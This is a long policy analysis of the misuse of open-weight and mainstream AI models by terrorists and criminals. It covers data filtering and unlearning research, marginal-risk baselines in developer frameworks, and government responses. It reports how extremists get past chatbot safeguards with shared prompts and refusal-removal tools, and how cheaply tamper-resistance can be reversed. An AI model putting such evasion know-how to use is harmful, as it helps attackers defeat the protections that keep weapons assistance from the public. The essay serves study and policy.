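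- McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used one to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.
- A 16-year-old used one to help write a manifesto before he stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025, as the German broadcaster DW reported.
- Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told a Cambridge researcher that it used six mainstream chatbots for planning attacks, building explosive devices and maintaining weapons. She interviewed 27 of them for the study, which The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes. Islamic State had reportedly trained the group's commanders to get past the chatbots' safeguards with prompts.

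Only one comparable report mentions a modified model, and it describes a claim made online rather than a plot. WYSU reports that a user in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. Nobody appears to have confirmed the claim. As far as these accounts show, the public record links ordinary chatbots to several attacks but modified text models to none. The type of model used in most of the other cases is unknown.

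*"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, reports a separate count of at least 11 plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026. The two totals overlap in subject and time, so adding them would count some cases twice.

#### Whether the AI made a difference

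None of these counts shows that AI caused the deaths linked to it. The boy in Pirkkala used a knife, and a better-written manifesto didn't make the knife more dangerous. Help with a bomb could matter much more, but to know whether it did, an investigator would have to establish that the advice was correct, that the attackers followed it, and that they wouldn't have found it elsewhere.

Experts quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a reprint of DW's report, said that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find bomb-making information online without AI. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, had three operational cases to discuss when it wrote its assessment, and it concluded that AI had not supplied a capability in any public case that would have been difficult to get by other means. That assessment predates much of the present record. The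 best reason to revisit it is the Boko Haram interviews, in which former members said that AI had helped the group make more powerful devices, but interviews can't show how much more slowly the group would have improved without AI.

Modified models may give users encouragement as well as information, and Samuel Hunter, the terrorism researcher who spoke to WYSU, worries more about the encouragement. He has seen modified models respond to talk of a bomb with cheerful praise, and imagines how that might affect someone with no other social contact. The availability argument doesn't address this concern, because search engines don't praise their users. There is little evidence yet of how often models give such encouragement or whether it changes what people do.

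#### Crime and hacking

The record outside terrorism is similar. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions of open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, which is evidence that such models are being supplied. Sokhansanj cites a team of researchers who demonstrated that they could produce ransomware with the help of a modified model, but neither this example nor the first includes an identified victim.

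An alarming recent case involved a closed model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, opens with the revelation a month earlier that someone had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. This is an odd opening for an article about open weights, but it may have been chosen because misuse of closed models is better documented, since a company that runs a model can look at what its customers asked.

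### What doesn't get recorded

When someone runs a model on a private computer, no company logs its use. Police may find the model on the computer, but only if they already have a reason to seize it. Cases also surface late, because an arrest or trial may come months or years after the misuse.

The number of recorded cases depends on two things:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that a case becomes public

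In a hypothetical example, 300 people misuse ordinary chatbots and 10% of the cases become public, while 100 people misuse modified models and 1% become public. The public record would then contain about 30 cases involving ordinary chatbots and one involving a modified model. Taken at face value, it would suggest that ordinary chatbots were misused 30 times as often as modified models, when they were misused three times as often.

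The absence of any recorded case has the same weakness. If 50 people had used modified models in plots and each had a 2% chance of being discovered, there would still be a 36% chance of no recorded case (0.98⁵⁰). If each had a 20% chance of being discovered, that probability would fall to about one in 70,000. Nobody knows which discovery rate is closer to the truth.

Poor detection alone doesn't show that a lot of misuse is going unnoticed. An attack that kills people is hard to hide, and investigators usually examine the attacker's devices afterwards, so if modified models had contributed to many successful attacks, some evidence would probably have emerged. Failed plots, fraud and private abuse are much easier to miss. Publicity may also inflate the count of AI cases in general, since the police and the press are likely to mention a chatbot even when it did nothing important.

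### What terrorists adopt

Many terrorism researchers doubt that new technology changes terrorism as much as people fear. Attackers have historically preferred means that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Broekaert and Clarke criticise the assumption that a technology must transform the threat because it makes destructive tactics possible. GNET gives the example of an AI-generated newsreader that a branch of Islamic State used for propaganda. It attracted a lot of attention in 2024, but the technique never became established, and extremists mostly went on making videos and images in the usual ways.

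In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight. He also expects it to strengthen counter-terrorism tools.

Tech Against Terrorism accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning about what terrorists prefer but draws the opposite conclusion. If terrorists like plain and dependable tools, they should like a model without refusals that runs on a private computer. Such a model is becoming cheap, simple and easy to adapt. It needs no account, and no company can monitor it or take it away.

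That description fits small models better than powerful ones. A model that runs on a home computer is private and cheap but has limited ability, and the largest open models need far more hardware than a lone attacker is likely to own. An attacker could rent access to a large modified model instead, but then an operator could read the requests and close the account. Such services were also rare until recently. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one modified model among the 529 on offer at a major hosting service. The reply from Tech Against Terrorism will get stronger as small models improve, since users will give up less ability for privacy.

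For now, mainstream chatbots meet the sceptics' own criteria fairly well, since they need no setup and people already know how to use them. DW reports that extremists share the cost of subscriptions and swap prompts that get the answers they want. Many models have weak safeguards anyway. Three in five failed a later round of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

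People have less reason to look for a modified model while ordinary ones meet their needs. If companies make those models' refusals harder to evade, some users will give up and others will switch to modified models. WYSU describes a cybercrime forum exchange in which someone who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a tool for removing them.

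## Experiments that keep dangerous knowledge out of models

Besides training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer can try to build one that lacks the knowledge to answer them. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, gives the example of a model that has never learned how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be much help with one even if it never refuses. In the formula that multiplies accuracy by compliance rate, refusals lower the compliance rate, while missing knowledge lowers accuracy, so removing this model's refusals exposes little.

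Developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of models in several ways. *Data filtering* removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. *Unlearning* further trains a model that has already learned the material, to suppress that knowledge. *Tamper resistance* is how much effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards by altering its weights. *Tamper-resistant training* tries to increase that effort, for instance by simulating attempts to remove the safeguards during training.

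### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on different versions of the same dataset. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the full dataset. For the others, the researchers first removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

Their simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist terms. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage, including a lot of harmless biology. For one model, the researchers had a small classifier recheck the flagged documents from the final stage and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that stage to about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

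Like Dombrowski and colleagues, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Someone who always chose the longest answer on this test would score 46%, against 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which a model rates each answer separately without seeing the rest. On the second version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. They also did much worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though unlearning lowered those scores slightly more. Filtering did not noticeably reduce abilities unrelated to biology.

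Filtering made a bigger difference when the researchers trained the models further on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what models with other safeguards could withstand. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid unlearning.

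Ten thousand steps is a lot by the standards of this research, but it is still a small amount of training in practice. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard costs under $100, assuming that suitable text is already available.

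O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is a weak barrier and think that good training material may be a stronger one. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. How much that expense would hinder someone depends on how available such material already is, since a person can train a model on whatever they can find.

The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original test, and they didn't train any of the models to hold a conversation. The study is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a small model, but it can't show how much less a filtered model would help someone with a long project.

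### Why halving the biology data had no visible effect

Results from the large developers are less encouraging. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that compared pairs of models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points, or a third. The low starting score left little room for a bigger effect.

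OpenAI saw no effect from cutting biology data in gpt-oss. Before pretraining, it had cut several biology datasets roughly in half and reused an older filter for weapons-related text. To study what an attacker could do with the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They gave both models the same training to remove refusals. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology than its general ability would predict, but it didn't.

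| Study | Weights in the model | What the developers took out | Effect on the targeted knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8–9% of all documents | Down to chance on the harder test |
| Chen and colleagues | Undisclosed | Documents a classifier judged harmful | A third of the score above chance |
| Wallace and colleagues | 116.8 billion | About half of several biology datasets | None visible |

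The most likely explanation is that halving the text on a subject is very different from removing it. Suppose 20 documents in the training data state a fact, and a developer drops half of all documents at random. The chance of removing all 20 is about one in a million. Even a filter that catches 95% of the relevant documents would miss at least one of the 20 about 64% of the time.

An experiment with better controls supports the same conclusion. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 800 million weights and tried to keep out specialist text on subjects including virology and cybersecurity. In one test they labelled only half the data, so the filter could catch only about half the specialist text. The filtered models still predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training.

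OpenAI's comparison was also loosely controlled. O'Brien and colleagues had trained matching models, so they could attribute a difference in scores to the filter. gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many other ways, so a modest loss of biological knowledge could easily go unnoticed. A capable model might also work out some of what it never read. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question and suggest that success may depend on details of the filtering that developers seldom publish.

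The gpt-oss result is partly good news for OpenAI, because if removing the data weakened the model so little, an attacker probably couldn't gain much quickly by adding the same data back.

### Larger models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found evidence that thorough filtering has a bigger effect as models grow. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and compared dropping whole documents with removing only the medical words and passages inside them. Removing only the words and passages reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, with less harm to knowledge of the neighbouring field of biology.

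Removing passages from the training data left their largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead left it level with an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

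Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This is evidence against the common worry that a model has to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions on it.

Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with up to five billion weights. They suggest that a small model learns mostly general knowledge of language from a specialist text, which it can get from any other text. A larger model already has this general knowledge, so more of what it learns from the specialist text is specific to the subject and is lost when the text is filtered out.

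Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins and left other predictions almost unchanged. This effect grew with model size, up to the largest model, which had three billion weights. Reversing the effect also cost more in larger models, but even the largest required only about $80 of computing.

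These models are small. Apart from Anthropic's, whose size is undisclosed, the largest model in the controlled comparisons has 6.9 billion weights. Moonshot's current model has more than 400 times as many. The trend could also weaken. Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more extensive filtering.

Most leading developers do some filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Bengio and colleagues name high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as the main difficulties. Some new models are trained on data that has had only basic filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing personal data and sexual content before pretraining, and leaves filters aimed at individual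 harms for future models.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who discovers a problem afterwards would have to pretrain the model again. Unlearning takes much less compute, and developers can apply it to a finished model, but it seems to hide knowledge more than delete it. When Roland and colleagues fine-tuned a model after unlearning, most of the suppressed ability came back.

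Methods designed to resist tampering have done somewhat better, but their inventors tend to overestimate them. Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing a defence often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. The few that last longer tend to make the model generally less knowledgeable and fluent.

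O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous subject, hoping it would interfere with accurate knowledge. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this in November with models of up to a billion weights, again using medicine as a stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text their largest models then needed to match an unfiltered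 model at predicting it.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering parts of documents | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

A twentyfold increase is large, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. But two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every method's token count is far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. This may be because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary, long before it can answer hard questions about them.

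So far, these methods have made the knowledge harder to recover, but they haven't prevented recovery. They can still be worthwhile. A safeguard that takes $100 and some skill to remove won't stop an expert team, but it may stop many beginners, at least until someone shares a copy of the model with the knowledge restored. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists more durable unlearning among its priorities, along with filters that developers could share.

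Roland and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to direct what the model learns about each sensitive subject into its own small module during pretraining. A developer can then delete the virology module, for example, before publishing the weights, and keep a complete version for approved users. A model with its module deleted resisted further training about as well as one trained on filtered data. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were missing, because what the model learned from unlabelled virology text still tended to end up in the virology module.

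### What a model can look up

Filtering the training data limits what a model remembers, but the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, then tested their models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract a question was based on. One of the unlearning methods made models bad at using the abstracts, but no safeguard or combination of safeguards in the study resisted both further training and supplied text.

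A filtered model with a search tool can still retrieve dangerous information from the web, which is a problem for both sides of the argument about availability. If removing refusals is harmless because the information is already online, then filtering achieves little too. Anyone who favours filtering because models add real danger has to explain why an attacker wouldn't connect the filtered model to a search engine.

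O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that when a search is enough to defeat the filter, the model probably offers little uplift, since the person could have searched without it. That is right for material that is easy to find and follow, but even a filtered model may be able to explain a source that the person couldn't have understood alone.

Someone still has to find that source and choose it over worse ones. The test with abstracts skipped that step because the models were given the right source every time. Its questions were also meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test showed that filtered models can answer questions from a text they are given, but not that they can help someone who is able to read the text without them.

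Human experts find better answers online than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues think models with more knowledge of a subject may also search better. A model with no knowledge of the subject may not use the right search terms or detect contradictions between sources. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this directly in large models.

*Look It Up* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. It found that web search made models substantially more accurate but didn't guarantee precise or reliable results. On questions about recent events, models did much better with a simple separate program that searched and gave them a summary of the top two results than with their own searching. The models evidently had trouble finding and choosing sources, but someone with modest programming skill could partly make up for that.

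*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (October 2026) tested models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. Tools for searching the literature raised the average score of Gemma 4, a fairly small model, from 34.7 to about 49, still below the four best models. The much larger GPT-5.4 gained little from them. Gemma 4 was not filtered, and a filtered model with strong general reasoning might make better use of what it finds. The result still suggests that search can make up for some, but not all, missing knowledge.

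Filtering therefore probably protects best against material that is public but obscure, scattered over many sources or hard to interpret. It helps least when clear instructions are available on a single web page, where refusals do little good either. If models get better at research, less public material will be hard for them to find, combine or interpret. A filtered model would still have an advantage over one that relies on refusals, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, not just remove the refusals.

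### Why facts are easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best on knowledge that is precise and appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues use this to explain why other researchers got poor results when they filtered out toxic or generally harmful text. Being rude, or agreeing to a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can learn to do it from almost any kind of text. After safety fine-tuning, some models trained on a smaller amount of harmful text were easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

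Dangerous knowledge is hardest to keep out of a model in subjects where harmful and harmless knowledge overlap. A filter that removes only text about weapons may leave most of the underlying science, while one that removes the science makes the model much less useful to biologists. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, both filtering and suppression made the models worse at biology, and their performance in medicine fell much more.

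Filtering is even harder in cybersecurity, because attacking a program requires skills that programmers want from a model every day, which are reading code, working out what it does, finding mistakes and testing guesses. A developer could remove articles on particular attacks, but couldn't remove the skill of finding bugs without ruining the model's usefulness for programming. Developers also wouldn't want to filter out the planning and persistence that gpt-oss lacked.

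Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their subjects, and their filter made models worse at predicting the text of research papers on it. They didn't test whether the models could break into computer systems. They warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) responds to this overlap by proposing to keep hazardous sentences in the training data but mark them with a special label, so that the model learns the material and also learns which parts of it call for a refusal. This avoids damaging neighbouring knowledge and may suit a closed model. In an open-weight model, the hazardous knowledge would still be in the weights, with only the refusals to block access to it.

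## How developers and governments choose the comparison

After a developer has measured what a model can do without its refusals, companies and governments often decide whether that is too dangerous by comparing the model with a baseline. The choice of baseline can determine the answer.

Suppose a type of attack would succeed once a year if nobody had AI, twice if attackers had only the best models of 2023, and six times if they had the models that developers have already released. A new model with its refusals removed would raise the number to 6.5. The table applies an invented rule that a release may add at most one success a year.

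| Baseline | Successes in the baseline | Added by the new model | Acceptable under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 5.5 | No |
| Best models of 2023 | 2 | 4.5 | No |
| Models already released | 6 | 0.5 | Yes |

Comparing a new model with those already released is the best guide to what a developer would achieve by withholding it, since most of the attacks would happen anyway. However, this comparison can make each model's added risk look small even as the total grows. A world without AI is a stable baseline, and researchers can approximate it by giving a control group only a search engine, but using it means counting risk that earlier models created against each new one. Comparing with what was available at a fixed past date, such as 2023, has the same drawback to a lesser degree, and it gets harder every year to establish what people could have done with the models of that time.

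### What company policies allow

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six organisations referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models.

| Company | What it compared its models with, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
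| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including current open-weight models |
| Meta | A world without "this particular model" |
| Google DeepMind | Similar public models with weaker security |
| OpenAI | A rival's high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | A rival that passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |

Amazon's wording is the closest to a baseline without AI, but "existing tools" might include other models. Read literally, Meta's test is the most permissive, because a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without it. If two equally capable models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

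OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and announce the change. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition requires very little when the rival's system is an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove.

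Williams and colleagues find this use of marginal risk unusual. For example, an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights. When European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones, they use the state of the art as a minimum standard. The closest precedent for the companies' reasoning may be virus research, where one more laboratory working with a familiar virus may add little risk, but that research is strictly regulated.

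The comparison is also easy to get wrong. A company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. It may overestimate how dangerous the rival's model is, or underestimate safeguards that the rival keeps secret. Both errors favour lowering its own safeguards, and so does commercial pressure. Companies have trouble judging even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

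A company that uses its clause may also take on legal risk. If it recognised a danger, protected people against it and then weakened the protection because a competitor had done less, it would struggle to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

### How the policies have changed

The OpenAI clause belongs to the company's Preparedness Framework, which in May OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach. In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment. The announcement doesn't mention competitors' releases.

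Anthropic has dropped the clause that Williams and colleagues quoted, but its policy now depends more on what competitors do. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and in consultation with governments. In 2024 it widened the exception to any case where a rival had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Both were exceptions to a strict rule that, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, originally committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

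Anthropic replaced that rule when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

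The new policy sets conditions on arguments about marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It also has to describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. When such an argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

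Anthropic also makes some commitments to be more cautious depending on what its competitors do. If it has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match them, but this commitment lapses if even one of them does not.

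Anthropic's policy uses one baseline to judge how dangerous a model is and another to help decide whether to release it. One of its thresholds covers a model that lets a well-resourced team develop a new biological or chemical weapon when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Rivals' progress therefore can't make an Anthropic model look less dangerous, although it can still help to justify releasing the model. This seems better than relying only on a moving baseline, because Anthropic has to acknowledge a serious absolute risk even if it judges its own share of that risk to be small and releases the model.

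### What the US government has done

The 2024 NTIA report also used a moving baseline. It defined marginal risk as the additional risk from powerful open-weight models compared with other existing technologies, including closed models and smaller models. Every new closed model therefore makes the next open one look less risky.

NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* covered only models with at least ten billion weights, the limit set in a 2023 executive order by President Biden. This left out models with about eight billion weights, which by 2025 was the size people most often modified to remove refusals. NTIA acknowledged this limitation, since better training can let a small model match an older and larger one.

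NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. It found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It also argued that a ban would stop researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they lacked.

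Monitoring was supposed to lead to action if necessary. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists steps that included measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones, setting benchmarks that could trigger a response, and restricting access if the evidence justified it. According to FedScoop, the government might also compel audits and disclosures where appropriate.

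NTIA hoped that the abilities of closed models would give early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. Most organisations that gave it an estimate put the lag between closed and open models at six to eighteen months. By July 2026, AISI's estimate for hacking was four to seven months, so governments now have less time to act on a warning.

Government policy then moved away from restrictions. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). An order to reduce regulation followed that month, then another aimed at state AI laws in December 2025 and, in March 2026, recommendations to Congress for a single federal approach (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

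Trump's order of 2 June 2026 brought back some government testing, but only for developers who agree to it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for publishing a model.

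The order doesn't specify a baseline or mention open weights. Since the benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't tell whether a model is covered because of what it can do or what it adds to existing models. The order also directs agencies to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which should help against attackers whatever model they use.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that the framework exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering including them. Early testing matters most for these models, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. The exemption could be justified if open models trail closed ones by several months, since the government may already have tested a closed model of similar ability. But if it tested that model with safeguards on, it would have learned little about an open model without them.

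### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act covers advanced models whether their weights are open or closed. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the code advises developers of all general-purpose models to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because developers of open-weight models can hardly monitor misuse afterwards, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling the people who build on a model about its risks.

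An open-weight developer has to deal with foreseeable modification before publishing the weights. Documentation can help someone who fine-tunes a model for a clinic and doesn't realise that its refusals may weaken, but it doesn't stop someone who removes them on purpose.

Williams and colleagues read the European code as allowing a developer to consider existing open models when deciding how well to protect its own weights from theft. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a developer may use the same comparison to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

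### The case for open weights

Developers and governments have to weigh any restriction against what users of open models would lose. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from the open-weight developer Z.AI, divide the benefits of open models into four groups: outside scrutiny, research, wider use, and a broader distribution of power.

The work on refusal directions depended on access to the models' internal activity, which published weights provide. Published weights also let outside researchers check a developer's claims and attack a model as a real adversary would. They don't let anyone repeat the original training, which would require the data and code.

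Local models keep records private and work where the internet is unreliable. A university or small firm can adapt one to a language that big developers neglect, and people defending computer systems can modify one during an attack without waiting for a supplier's permission.

Supporters also want to avoid dependence on a few companies and countries. With open weights, new firms can compete without paying to train a leading model from scratch, and developing countries can build on existing models. More people can then influence how developers and governments test and regulate AI. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who criticize current practice, accept much of this argument. They wrote in Transformer that open weights give startups, teachers and governments tools they otherwise couldn't use, but warned that one serious misuse could turn the public against openness altogether.

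There is less evidence about the size of these benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national incomes worldwide in the long run. Both estimates concern older kinds of openness, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that studies of open-weight AI are scarce.

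A fair comparison should use the same baseline for benefits as for risks. If a new open model adds little danger because an equally good one is already available, it probably adds little benefit for a clinic or a researcher too. A partial exception is that a second supplier makes users less dependent on the first, even when its model is no better. Someone who counts all the benefits of open models, rather than only what a new one adds, should count all the harms as well.

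### Proposals and what they cost

#### Testing without refusals

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get it to do, rather than by how it behaves at release. Before publishing the model, developers would fine-tune it, tamper with it in other ways, and give auditors full access to its weights. Under this framework, a full open release is appropriate only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions without safeguards.

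They distinguish four kinds of people who might misuse a model: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the model's developer. A test that simulates only a skilled developer with one computer will underestimate what such an organisation could do.

The main drawback of this testing is that it takes money and expertise. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, which a university or small company couldn't match. Testers also can't try every method an attacker might use. Besides fine-tuning, people can edit a model's weights, merge it with another model or train a new model on its answers, so a reassuring result always leaves some doubt.

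To limit the burden, Tse and colleagues would require the most testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. This is reasonable at any one moment, but the best closed models keep improving. A model well below them in 2027 may be more dangerous than one that led the field in 2025, yet it would get less scrutiny. They recommend that developers periodically review whether growing capabilities have changed the right threshold for release, but a fixed minimum standard of testing for any model above a certain level of ability would address the problem more directly.

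#### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to vetted testers, then through a hosted service, and later as downloadable weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before the company widened access, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The delay gives defenders time to use the new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers can run it privately. It also gives the developer a chance to stop the release. But people who need local models have to wait for the last stage, which is as irreversible as an immediate release. After GLM-5.3 became downloadable, it could still turn published software repairs into working attacks.

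Özcan and colleagues propose making the conditions stricter as models become more capable. In Transformer, they suggested that only verified users might get the weights of some future models, and only for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. This would preserve much research and some private use, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, which could favour established institutions and undermine the independence that supporters value. If one approved user leaked the weights, people without approval could get them too.

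Licences are an easier way to impose conditions, but a weak one. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

#### Duties for hosting platforms

Hosting platforms are the only place where a company can still act after a model is published. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring modified models that are publicly hosted and sharing early warnings about misuse. They also describe hidden fingerprints that could help trace a modified model to its source, although these are harder to preserve when users can alter the weights.

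A few accounts supply most downloads of models without refusals, so legally requiring platforms to check popular uploads could have a large effect. Like any ban on modified models, the rule would also restrict legitimate users and miss private copies. Platforms would have to pay for the checks, which large ones could afford more easily than small ones, so the rule might concentrate hosting on fewer platforms.
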